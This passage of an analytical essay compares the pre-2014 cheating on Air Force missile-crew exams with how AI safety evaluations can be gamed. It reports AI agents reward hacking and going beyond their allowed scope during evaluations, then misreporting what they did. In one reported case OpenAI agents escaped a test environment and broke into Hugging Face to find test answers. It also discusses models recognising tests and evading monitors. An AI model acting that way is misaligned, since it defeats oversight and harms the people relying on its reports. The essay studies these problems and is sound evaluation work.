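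In 2008, the Defense Science Board proposed ending parallel inspections, which would have removed one redundancy, but Hagel did not commit to the proposal. His promise is evidence of what the Pentagon intended, but it does not show that units received fewer inspections.

There is firmer evidence that commanders regained some control over staff assistance visits, which had come to resemble inspections. Under Air Force Global Strike Command's 2023 rules, a wing or group commander requests such a visit to the wing's crew evaluation office and chooses what the visitors review. Headquarters may still conduct graded evaluations during a visit, so asking for help carries some risk.

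The same rules assign crew evaluators to a Wing Inspection Team, which fits the recommendation that units inspect themselves. The rules do not show how much weight outside inspectors give to that team's findings. Outside inspections still have consequences for individuals, because a simulator evaluation during an NSI counts toward an officer's qualification. An officer who fails it cannot stand alerts until passing another.

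The clearest change to the PRP concerns the airmen who guard nuclear weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) that these guards no longer needed separate PRP certification and instead came under the standards for all Air Force security personnel who carry weapons. The guard force had about 4,600 funded positions in 2021, so the change substantially reduced the number of people whose files the program had to cover.

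Guards generally liked the change, but some worried that the new standards could also keep people off duty and create paperwork. GAO had asked each unit to choose at least five people to interview, so the interviewees' views may not represent the whole force. Missile crews remained in the PRP. GAO did not report how often units suspended people or how long they spent reviewing files, so we cannot tell from its findings whether the program became less burdensome for those still in it.

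### Counting reforms without measuring their effects

One year after the investigation, Lowther found that 98 percent of the Force Improvement Program's recommendations "either have been or are being implemented", a figure that includes work still under way. Lowther, who had interviewed more than 50 people at the bases, considered the long-term effects uncertain.

GAO tracked the wider set of reforms for longer. The Pentagon had divided the recommendations of the 2014 reviews into 247 actions. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2020) reported that 91 of these were still open, many of them past their expected completion dates. By May 2021, the Pentagon had closed 165, and 11 more were awaiting final approval. Officials said the pandemic had slowed the process. These totals combine inspection reforms with staffing, equipment and many other matters, so they don't show how much of the inspection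 reform the Pentagon had finished.

Before closing a recommendation, officials were supposed to check that the action taken had fixed the underlying problem. For many recommendations, one of their main measures was a survey of each unit's climate. GAO judged the survey data unreliable because some results carried the wrong unit's code, some commanders had not run the survey every year, and the questions kept changing. Before 2020, the survey had no category for morale.

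On average, only 37 percent of Air Force personnel responded to the surveys from 2014 to 2019. If 70 percent of those who responded had reported good morale, the true share could have been anywhere from 26 to 89 percent, depending on the morale of those who didn't respond. The surveys were designed to help commanders deal with current problems in their own units and were poorly suited to tracking reform over several years.

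Hagel had created a senior review group because earlier reforms had lacked follow-up. The Pentagon disbanded it in January 2021. Its successor had not met by August, and a third body later took over. In October 2022, the Pentagon ordered annual reviews of the measures it used to judge the remaining 2014 recommendations, which GAO accepted as a sufficient response to its criticism. The order gave officials a reason to replace bad measures, but it was not evidence that conditions had improved.

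Capt. Kristin Selvidge, who had served at Malmstrom since 2011, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that junior officers had once been afraid to ask their leaders questions, but that the new leaders were more approachable. The magazine also reported that more officers were staying in the missile field, but gave no figures. The Air Force had created more mid-career jobs and decided to keep new missile officers in the field permanently, so retention could have risen even if morale had not.

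Bruce Blair, the former missileer, doubted that changes to testing would be enough. He told NPR that crews knew their mission was no longer the priority it had been during the Cold War and were doing "whatever it takes to get by". Better exams would not fix that, though they could make cheating less useful.

Neither Lowther nor GAO measured whether officers cheated less. Outsiders can learn little from inspection results because the Joint Chiefs of Staff classified the grades in 2017. Global Strike Command could use its own records to compare each wing's ratings with those from headquarters evaluators, since its rules call for headquarters to test a sample of crews at each wing every year. If a wing's own evaluators passed nearly everyone while headquarters evaluators failed many more, the wing's ratings would be suspect.

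One year's results might not be enough to show whether local evaluators grade too leniently. Suppose that local evaluators pass 98 percent of officers, but headquarters evaluators would pass only 90 percent. Headquarters evaluators would then fail an average of two officers in 20 evaluations. But even if the true failure rate were only 2 percent, two or more failures would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. To distinguish lenient grading from chance, the command would need to combine several years of results, or results from all three wings.

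## How AI safety scores come under the same pressures

Like a missile wing before 2014, an AI developer often writes its own tests, runs them, and reports the results to people who can't easily check them. Both the company and the model are being tested, and either can make a score misleading. The company's plans and reputation depend on the results, and developers train models by rewarding high scores.

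### What companies decide with the results

A poor result can keep a model out of use. Before letting its own staff use a model, OpenAI runs a "blocking" evaluation of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

A test result can also trigger safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI tested an upcoming model, Astra, and said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. In response, it expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

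Customers and the public use safety results to compare companies. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes results from 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, in reports on 78 models. Most public data on AI model safety still comes from the developers' own evaluations.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the developer of Claude, were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026. At such a time, a delayed release or a poor comparison with a competitor could be expensive.

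Missileers always wanted higher scores, whereas the score an AI company wants depends on the test. It wants high scores for skill and for the strength of its safeguards. But it has a reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, since a high score can mean delays and costly security.

### Choosing among 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It measures general quality, not safety, but it is a well-documented example of what companies can do when they can retake a test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several variants of a model on the Arena before release and withdraw any scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 private variants in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4.

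A missileer who could take an exam 27 times and hand in only the best paper would get a higher score without learning anything. The gain depends on how much luck affects each score. If 27 model variants are equally good, the best of their scores will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the gain is about 20 points.

Meta's variants probably differed in quality, so the highest score would have reflected some real merit as well as luck. Building several versions and releasing the best is also ordinary engineering. But the public sees a selected score and takes it for a typical one. Each score can be genuine, unlike those of the missileers who received answers by phone.

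The study found that access to the Arena's data gave companies another advantage. It conservatively estimated that even limited extra data could raise scores on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same source, by up to 112 percent in relative terms, which would turn a score of 20 into about 42. The study concluded that models were adapting to the Arena's peculiarities without improving in general, much as an officer might learn an examiner's favorite questions.

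### A coding test that wore out

A test can also lose its value when nobody selects the scores. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. A model has to write a fix for each problem, and an automatic grader checks whether the fix works. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so the company investigated whether the remaining problems were too hard or faulty. It audited 27.6 percent of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions.

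That comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent. If the grader rejected every honest solution to those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. A model's score of 95 percent would then be suspicious, like an officer's perfect scores on all 36 exams in a year.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions, which it compared to giving out exam questions and answers beforehand. Unlike at Malmstrom, nobody had to send the answers, because the problems came from public software projects and developers train models on large amounts of public text.

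Even a genuine pass could overstate the quality of a solution. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, recruited four people who maintain projects in the benchmark to review solutions that the grader had accepted. They would have refused to add many of them to their projects (METR, 2026). The sample is small, with four reviewers covering 95 of the 500 problems, but the reviewers make such decisions in practice.

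OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI, the leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Models did become much better programmers in that time, but the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from skill. Examiners in the nuclear forces also wrote harder questions when too many people did well. AI researchers have a better reason to do so, because they can't use a test to compare the leading models when all of them get nearly perfect scores.

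These faults matter for safety because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, so the company may take precautions too early. It may take them too late if a faulty grader makes the model look less capable.

### A speed-up of just under two

Anthropic judges its own models in the risk reports it publishes. One of the risks is that AI could speed up AI research so much that people have too little time to find and fix problems. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

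The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

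METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. It also thought that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. A company with a speed-up of 1.3 could have used the same words. Similarly, a commander who read only that Minot had passed its inspection in March 2013 would not have learned that its missile crews had scored poorly.

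METR's own later estimate shows that measurements of AI progress are too imprecise to distinguish a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2.03. Most of its team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

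The public evidence doesn't show why Anthropic chose its wording. It may have wanted to stay below the threshold, or it may only have been summarizing its best estimate. It did give METR the private version, which expressed more doubt. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

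METR had also criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. In that report, Anthropic argued that AI could not yet automate research, based partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026) found that the survey summary had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR also considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

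### What outside evaluators can see and publish

METR found these weaknesses because Anthropic gave it access, on terms that have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

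METR had much better access for its study of accelerating research, and described that access as "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). It received internal data, interviewed staff and kept control of its conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

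When the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, an outside inspector, disagreed with an Air Force rating, senior officials could have read its findings but did not. METR's readers have a different problem, because they know its conclusion but can't check much of the evidence for it. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to criticize it. METR's reviews show little sign of this, but a less established evaluator might find it harder to be blunt.

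Evaluators can also miss things that nobody has asked them to test. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 11 months in one setting, affecting 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then downgraded its own verdict from February. A test of the filters would not have revealed that they were off in that setting. Similarly, inspectors of bomber units did not question the missing custody checks before the Minot flight. Anthropic found and published the filter failure itself.

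### The release that OpenAI canceled

Companies do not always give in to pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that the tests had found the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

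This is strong evidence that a company can fail its own test and accept the consequences. OpenAI gave up a major product while competing with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares. It could probably have interpreted the results more favorably, since no outsider had published a failing result.

It is weaker evidence about the tests that companies pass. Outsiders hear about a failure when a company announces it or an employee talks to a reporter, but they can't count the doubtful results that a company accepted. Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. If an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing an alignment test by luck, and a company tests five unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

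OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's test, which is a good sign because OpenAI did not write that test. But cheating is only one part of alignment. And because Gray Swan tests models when companies release them, its results can't show how much the new version improved on the canceled one.

### Training on the score

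Missileers wanted high scores because of what the scores could earn them, but a model can learn to game its scores without such a motive. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task, the training reinforces that too. Researchers call this reward hacking. Researchers who say that a model "cheats" are describing its behavior and need not assume that it has feelings or intentions.

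The comparison is simpler in training than in the earlier model of an officer's choice. Suppose that a model solves a hard task honestly 20 percent of the time, that its shortcut works 90 percent of the time, and that the grader gives nothing for a shortcut it detects. If the grader detects a share d of shortcuts, the shortcut earns more on average as long as:

0.9(1 − d) > 0.2

This holds until the grader detects about 78 percent of shortcuts. On an easier task that the model solves honestly 85 percent of the time, detecting 6 percent is enough to discourage them. Cheating is therefore hardest to discourage on difficult tasks, which are also the hardest for people to check. Training can also make a model reluctant to cheat, which may be why some models cheat much less than others.

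### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

Gray Swan tested how often models cheat on ordinary tasks when they work as agents, carrying out a series of actions with little supervision. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design, with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and five runs of each variant. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

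The published rate is the average share of runs with cheating across the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists results from across the range:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
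| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck. All these developers had strong reasons to want high scores, so pressure alone does not determine how much a model cheats. Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. But OpenAI's two models differ by only three cases of cheating in a thousand runs. A customer who chose between them on that difference would make the same mistake as a commander who ranked officers by a point or two.

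A rate of 0.8 percent could still matter because people use these systems so much. An agent that carried out a million tasks a day and cheated at that rate would cheat 8,000 times a day. The real number would probably be lower, because evaluators design scenarios to give the agent an opportunity to cheat, and many everyday tasks offer none. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported the concern that such behavior would carry over to more important work. In an August 2026 Anthropic study that supports this concern, models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

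### Cheating on tests of hacking ability

Cheating is more common on some tests of dangerous abilities. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and most did not admit it when asked. Nobody had told the models to cheat. UK AISI counted any action that went beyond the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating. Its automated monitor could miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also searched its own records and found models that had used leaked solutions or exploited weaknesses in the grading.

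In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but only 26.1 percent when passes gained by cheating were excluded, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. Warnings reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest warning.

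When an AI model cheats on a test, the way it cheats can show what it is able to do. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later and paused the training of new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The break-in demonstrated the skill that the test was supposed to measure, whereas missileers who copied answers gave no evidence that they could launch a missile, and the Navy reactor instructors in Charleston who used a stolen answer file gave none that they could run a reactor.

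Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, so a pass may only show how a model behaves when it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic lists models' ability to recognize tests among the limitations of its August report.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Cheating can spread among AI agents that work together, as answer-sharing spread among officers at Malmstrom. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and they had been told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

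Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

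These experiments have a comparison group, which the Malmstrom investigation lacked. The earlier formula for the share of cheating that a cause explains, (c₁ − c₀) / c₁, requires c₀, which nobody could observe for missileers. For the agents on a new problem, c₁ is 70 percent and c₀ is 32 percent, so seeing the accepted cheat accounts for about 54 percent of the cheating.

The causes probably differ between missileers and agents. Missileers worried about reporting friends, believed their leaders knew about the cheating, and fell behind colleagues who cheated. The agents had no careers to protect. They may simply have treated a teammate's accepted work as a guide to what the task required, since language models readily follow examples. Lieutenants new to Malmstrom may also have followed their colleagues' example, but they had personal reasons to continue as well.

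### Where the comparison with missile crews fails

| | Missile exams before 2014 | AI safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards a good score | Better jobs and fewer alerts | For the company, sales and reputation; for the model, training that reinforces whatever scored well |
| Who writes and grades the test | The wing | Often the developer, sometimes an outside group |
| How often the examinee can repeat it | A new exam each month | Thousands of times |
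| How answers leak | Colleagues send them | Training data contains them, or the model finds them |
| Evidence of cheating | Messages on phones | Detailed records of the model's actions, for those with access |

AI evaluators have a major advantage over nuclear inspectors because they can easily retest a model. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand takes almost 3,000 error-free actions. No inspection team could watch that many, but an evaluator can run a model 3,000 times.

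Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance on its result, but it doesn't show how a model behaves in situations the test leaves out. Suppose a model always cheats in 5 percent of the kinds of situations it will meet and never in the rest. If an evaluator picks 25 kinds at random, the chance that the model cheats in none of them is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent. Testing each kind 5,000 times instead of five doesn't change that chance.

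A mistaken pass on an AI safety test affects every copy of the model. At Malmstrom, a mistaken pass affected one officer, who worked beside a partner with different strengths and weaknesses. Copies of a model all have the same weaknesses, so if a company uses one copy to check another, both may make the same mistake.

A model has no career to lose, so punishment works differently on it. Fear of punishment could deter a missileer from cheating or, as in Charleston, lead someone to report a cheating ring. In training, a developer can penalize only the cheating it detects, and the model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to cheat. But a developer can also inspect and retrain a model in ways that a commander could not inspect or retrain an officer.

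The biggest difference for outsiders is who can order a test. Missile wings belonged to a chain of command, so headquarters could impose the surprise retest of January 2014 without asking them. METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, took place because the company agreed to it, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

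## Which remedies carry over to AI safety evaluation

AI companies can no longer decide entirely for themselves how to test their models. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and follow them. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, and companies can show they meet these by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

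| | SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | EU code of practice, as published in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that signed; the safety chapter covers only the most capable models |
| Testing | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize the results for each new model | Assess serious risks before release and report to the EU's AI Office |
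| Outside evaluators | Describe how the company uses them and how far they were involved | Use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against certain safety staff; an anonymous internal channel | No retaliation; yearly information about the company's policy |
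| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A safety framework is a company's own document on which AI abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 specifies no tests or pass marks. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) judged the law "foundational but limited".

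A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so one that promises detailed tests takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises little. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish. The nuclear forces had the opposite problem, because headquarters kept adding rules until no unit could follow them all.

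### Thresholds in place of rankings

When the Air Force switched to pass-fail grading, commanders could no longer rank officers by a point or two. AI companies can likewise ask only whether a result is bad enough to require a particular safeguard. Their frameworks already contain such thresholds, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe them. Customers could also set a maximum cheating rate instead of looking for the model with the lowest rate.

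Thresholds shift the pressure to results near the threshold, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI had sped up its research by just under a factor of two. Setting the threshold well below the point of danger helps. Suppose that a speed-up of 2 would be dangerous, that the true figure is 2.2, and that estimates typically miss by 0.4. The company's estimate would then fall below 2 about 31 percent of the time, but below 1.5 only 4 percent of the time. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. If the true figure were 1.4, the estimate would exceed 1.5 about 40 percent of the time, but would exceed 2 only 7 percent of the time.

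An early-warning threshold works only if crossing it prompts a company to prepare rather than disgracing it. METR described Anthropic's threshold as an early warning. A company that saw its threshold this way would have less reason to care whether its estimate fell just below it, at 1.97, or just above it, at 2.03.

Companies also choose their own thresholds and can change them. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. Outsiders can then object, but the law does not give them a veto.

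### Keeping test material out of training

Bomber crews receive their exam questions in advance, which works because a person who studies the whole list learns much of the job. An AI model could learn every answer on such a list without becoming better at similar problems. Evaluators therefore need to keep the test cases private, though developers can publish the rules a model has to follow.

Some already do, including Gray Swan. An evaluator can also publish half of a test and keep the other half secret. Suppose a model gets 90 percent on 200 public questions and 80 percent on 200 private ones of equal difficulty. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries, so the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the public questions had leaked into training. With only 20 questions in each half, chance could easily produce the same gap.

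Private test questions are harder for outsiders to check. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified were easier to confirm because anyone could read the problems. A secret test might reject correct answers for years without anyone noticing. To catch such errors, a second evaluator could inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. Private tests also become less useful as companies learn what they cover, so someone has to keep funding new ones.

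Developers should also keep some of their monitors out of training, since penalizing a model for what a monitor catches can teach it to avoid detection. A clean report from a monitor kept out of training is better evidence, but developers give up a signal they could use to improve the model. SB 53 has no rule about separating tests from training.

### Outside inspectors whose findings can change the rating

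The Defense Threat Reduction Agency could disagree with an Air Force inspection without changing the unit's rating. Most outside evaluators of AI are in a similar position. They can criticize a company's conclusion, but the company decides what to conclude and whether to release the model.

Independent evaluators' access to Anthropic has improved. The company could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August risk report, though they expected later work to have different terms. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR evaluators had moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive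 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

For its November study of accelerating research, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but they know roughly how much is missing. Similarly, when companies redact documents that SB 53 requires them to publish, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later find out whether a company had hidden something embarrassing.

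Heavy redaction is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

It is harder to tell whether outside findings change what companies conclude. Anthropic did not have to change its conclusion when METR criticized its February report. Cotra noted that in early November Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. METR published its study that week, and within days Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR may have had some influence, though Anthropic gave a different reason.

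Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but an evaluator without authority can still give the public information that a company would not have volunteered, as METR did in its reviews.

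Money may also influence evaluators. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, much as Air Force inspectors could be too sympathetic to units in their own service. METR relies mainly on donations and does not accept funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models. Anthropic will pay its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better.

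Governments could give evaluators more authority. Under the AI Act, the European Commission is due to gain powers in August 2026 to demand information, test models itself and restrict a model's sale. The UK and US AI institutes have mostly tested models by agreement with the companies. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but Duball describes the accord as self-regulatory in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full study.

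The best argument against binding verdicts is that evaluators don't yet agree on how to reach them. Anthropic notes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many questions about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Air Force inspectors with vague standards argued with one another about grades. A regulator that enforced an immature test could also make companies work toward the wrong goal. A more modest rule would require a company to publish a detailed answer to any serious outside objection before it releases the model.

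### Checking the inspectors

The Defense Science Board's proposal to have outsiders assess the Air Force's inspectors has a counterpart in AI. Someone can check an evaluation by hiding known faults in a model or its records and seeing how many the evaluators find. Suppose they find 8 of 10 planted faults, along with 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the model has about 15 real faults (12/0.8), and the evaluators have missed about three. With only ten planted faults, this estimate is very rough, and the true total could be from 12 to about 27.

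METR has done something similar with the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking such a system and found new vulnerabilities. These results give outsiders a reason to doubt a company's claim that its monitors have found nothing.

Evaluators also need to test models without causing harm. During UK AISI's own security tests, AI agents took unauthorized actions, including creating fake human identities (Moody, 2026), and the institute published a report about it. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks by outsiders on its systems. It believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information, but treated both attacks as near-misses and spent more on security. It also did an initial search of its past evaluations and found no evidence that agents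 had hacked anyone.

Checking evaluators takes time from the few people qualified to do it. In the nuclear forces, inspection teams drew experienced staff away from the units, and AI evaluation could have the same problem. Planting faults is a relatively quick way to check evaluators because the person who planted the faults already knows what the evaluators should find.

### Judging performance in real use

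METR (2026) has already judged a model partly by its record outside testing. In March it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR was worried that the model's ability to recognize tests had weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

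The number of uses without a particular failure gives a rough limit on how common that failure can be. As with error-free inspections, a million such uses would put the rate below about three in a million, with 95 percent confidence, if future use resembles past use. But this assumes that every failure would have been noticed. If monitors catch only one failure in ten, the limit rises to about 30 in a million. A period without reported failures also doesn't prove that the safeguards are working, as Anthropic's inactive filters showed.

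A company can't responsibly wait for a catastrophe to learn that a model can cause one, just as commanders couldn't wait for a war to judge missile crews. Real use is therefore most useful for finding common, moderate failures, and tests have to cover the rare and extreme ones. A company can gradually increase the number of users and the model's permissions to limit the damage while it gathers evidence.

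Some of the danger comes before release, when a company's own staff use a new model. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 addresses companies' internal use of models, but it defines incidents much more narrowly than that would suggest. Companies have to report loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numerical values that determine how it behaves), only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).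 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The EU code would probably cover a similar attack, because it also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

Regulators learn the most from near-misses because catastrophes are rare. But with a broader definition of a reportable incident, companies could send in thousands of trivial reports, as Air Force maintainers did with scratched warhead components. Regulators could avoid this by asking for quick reports only when a model crosses a boundary meant to contain it, and for monthly totals of smaller failures.

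### Protecting people who report faults

For about two years, nobody at Malmstrom reported the sharing of exam answers. SB 53 is meant to make reporting easier at AI companies. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Each quarter, they must also share the reports with their officers and directors, except that an officer or director accused in a report is not sent that report.

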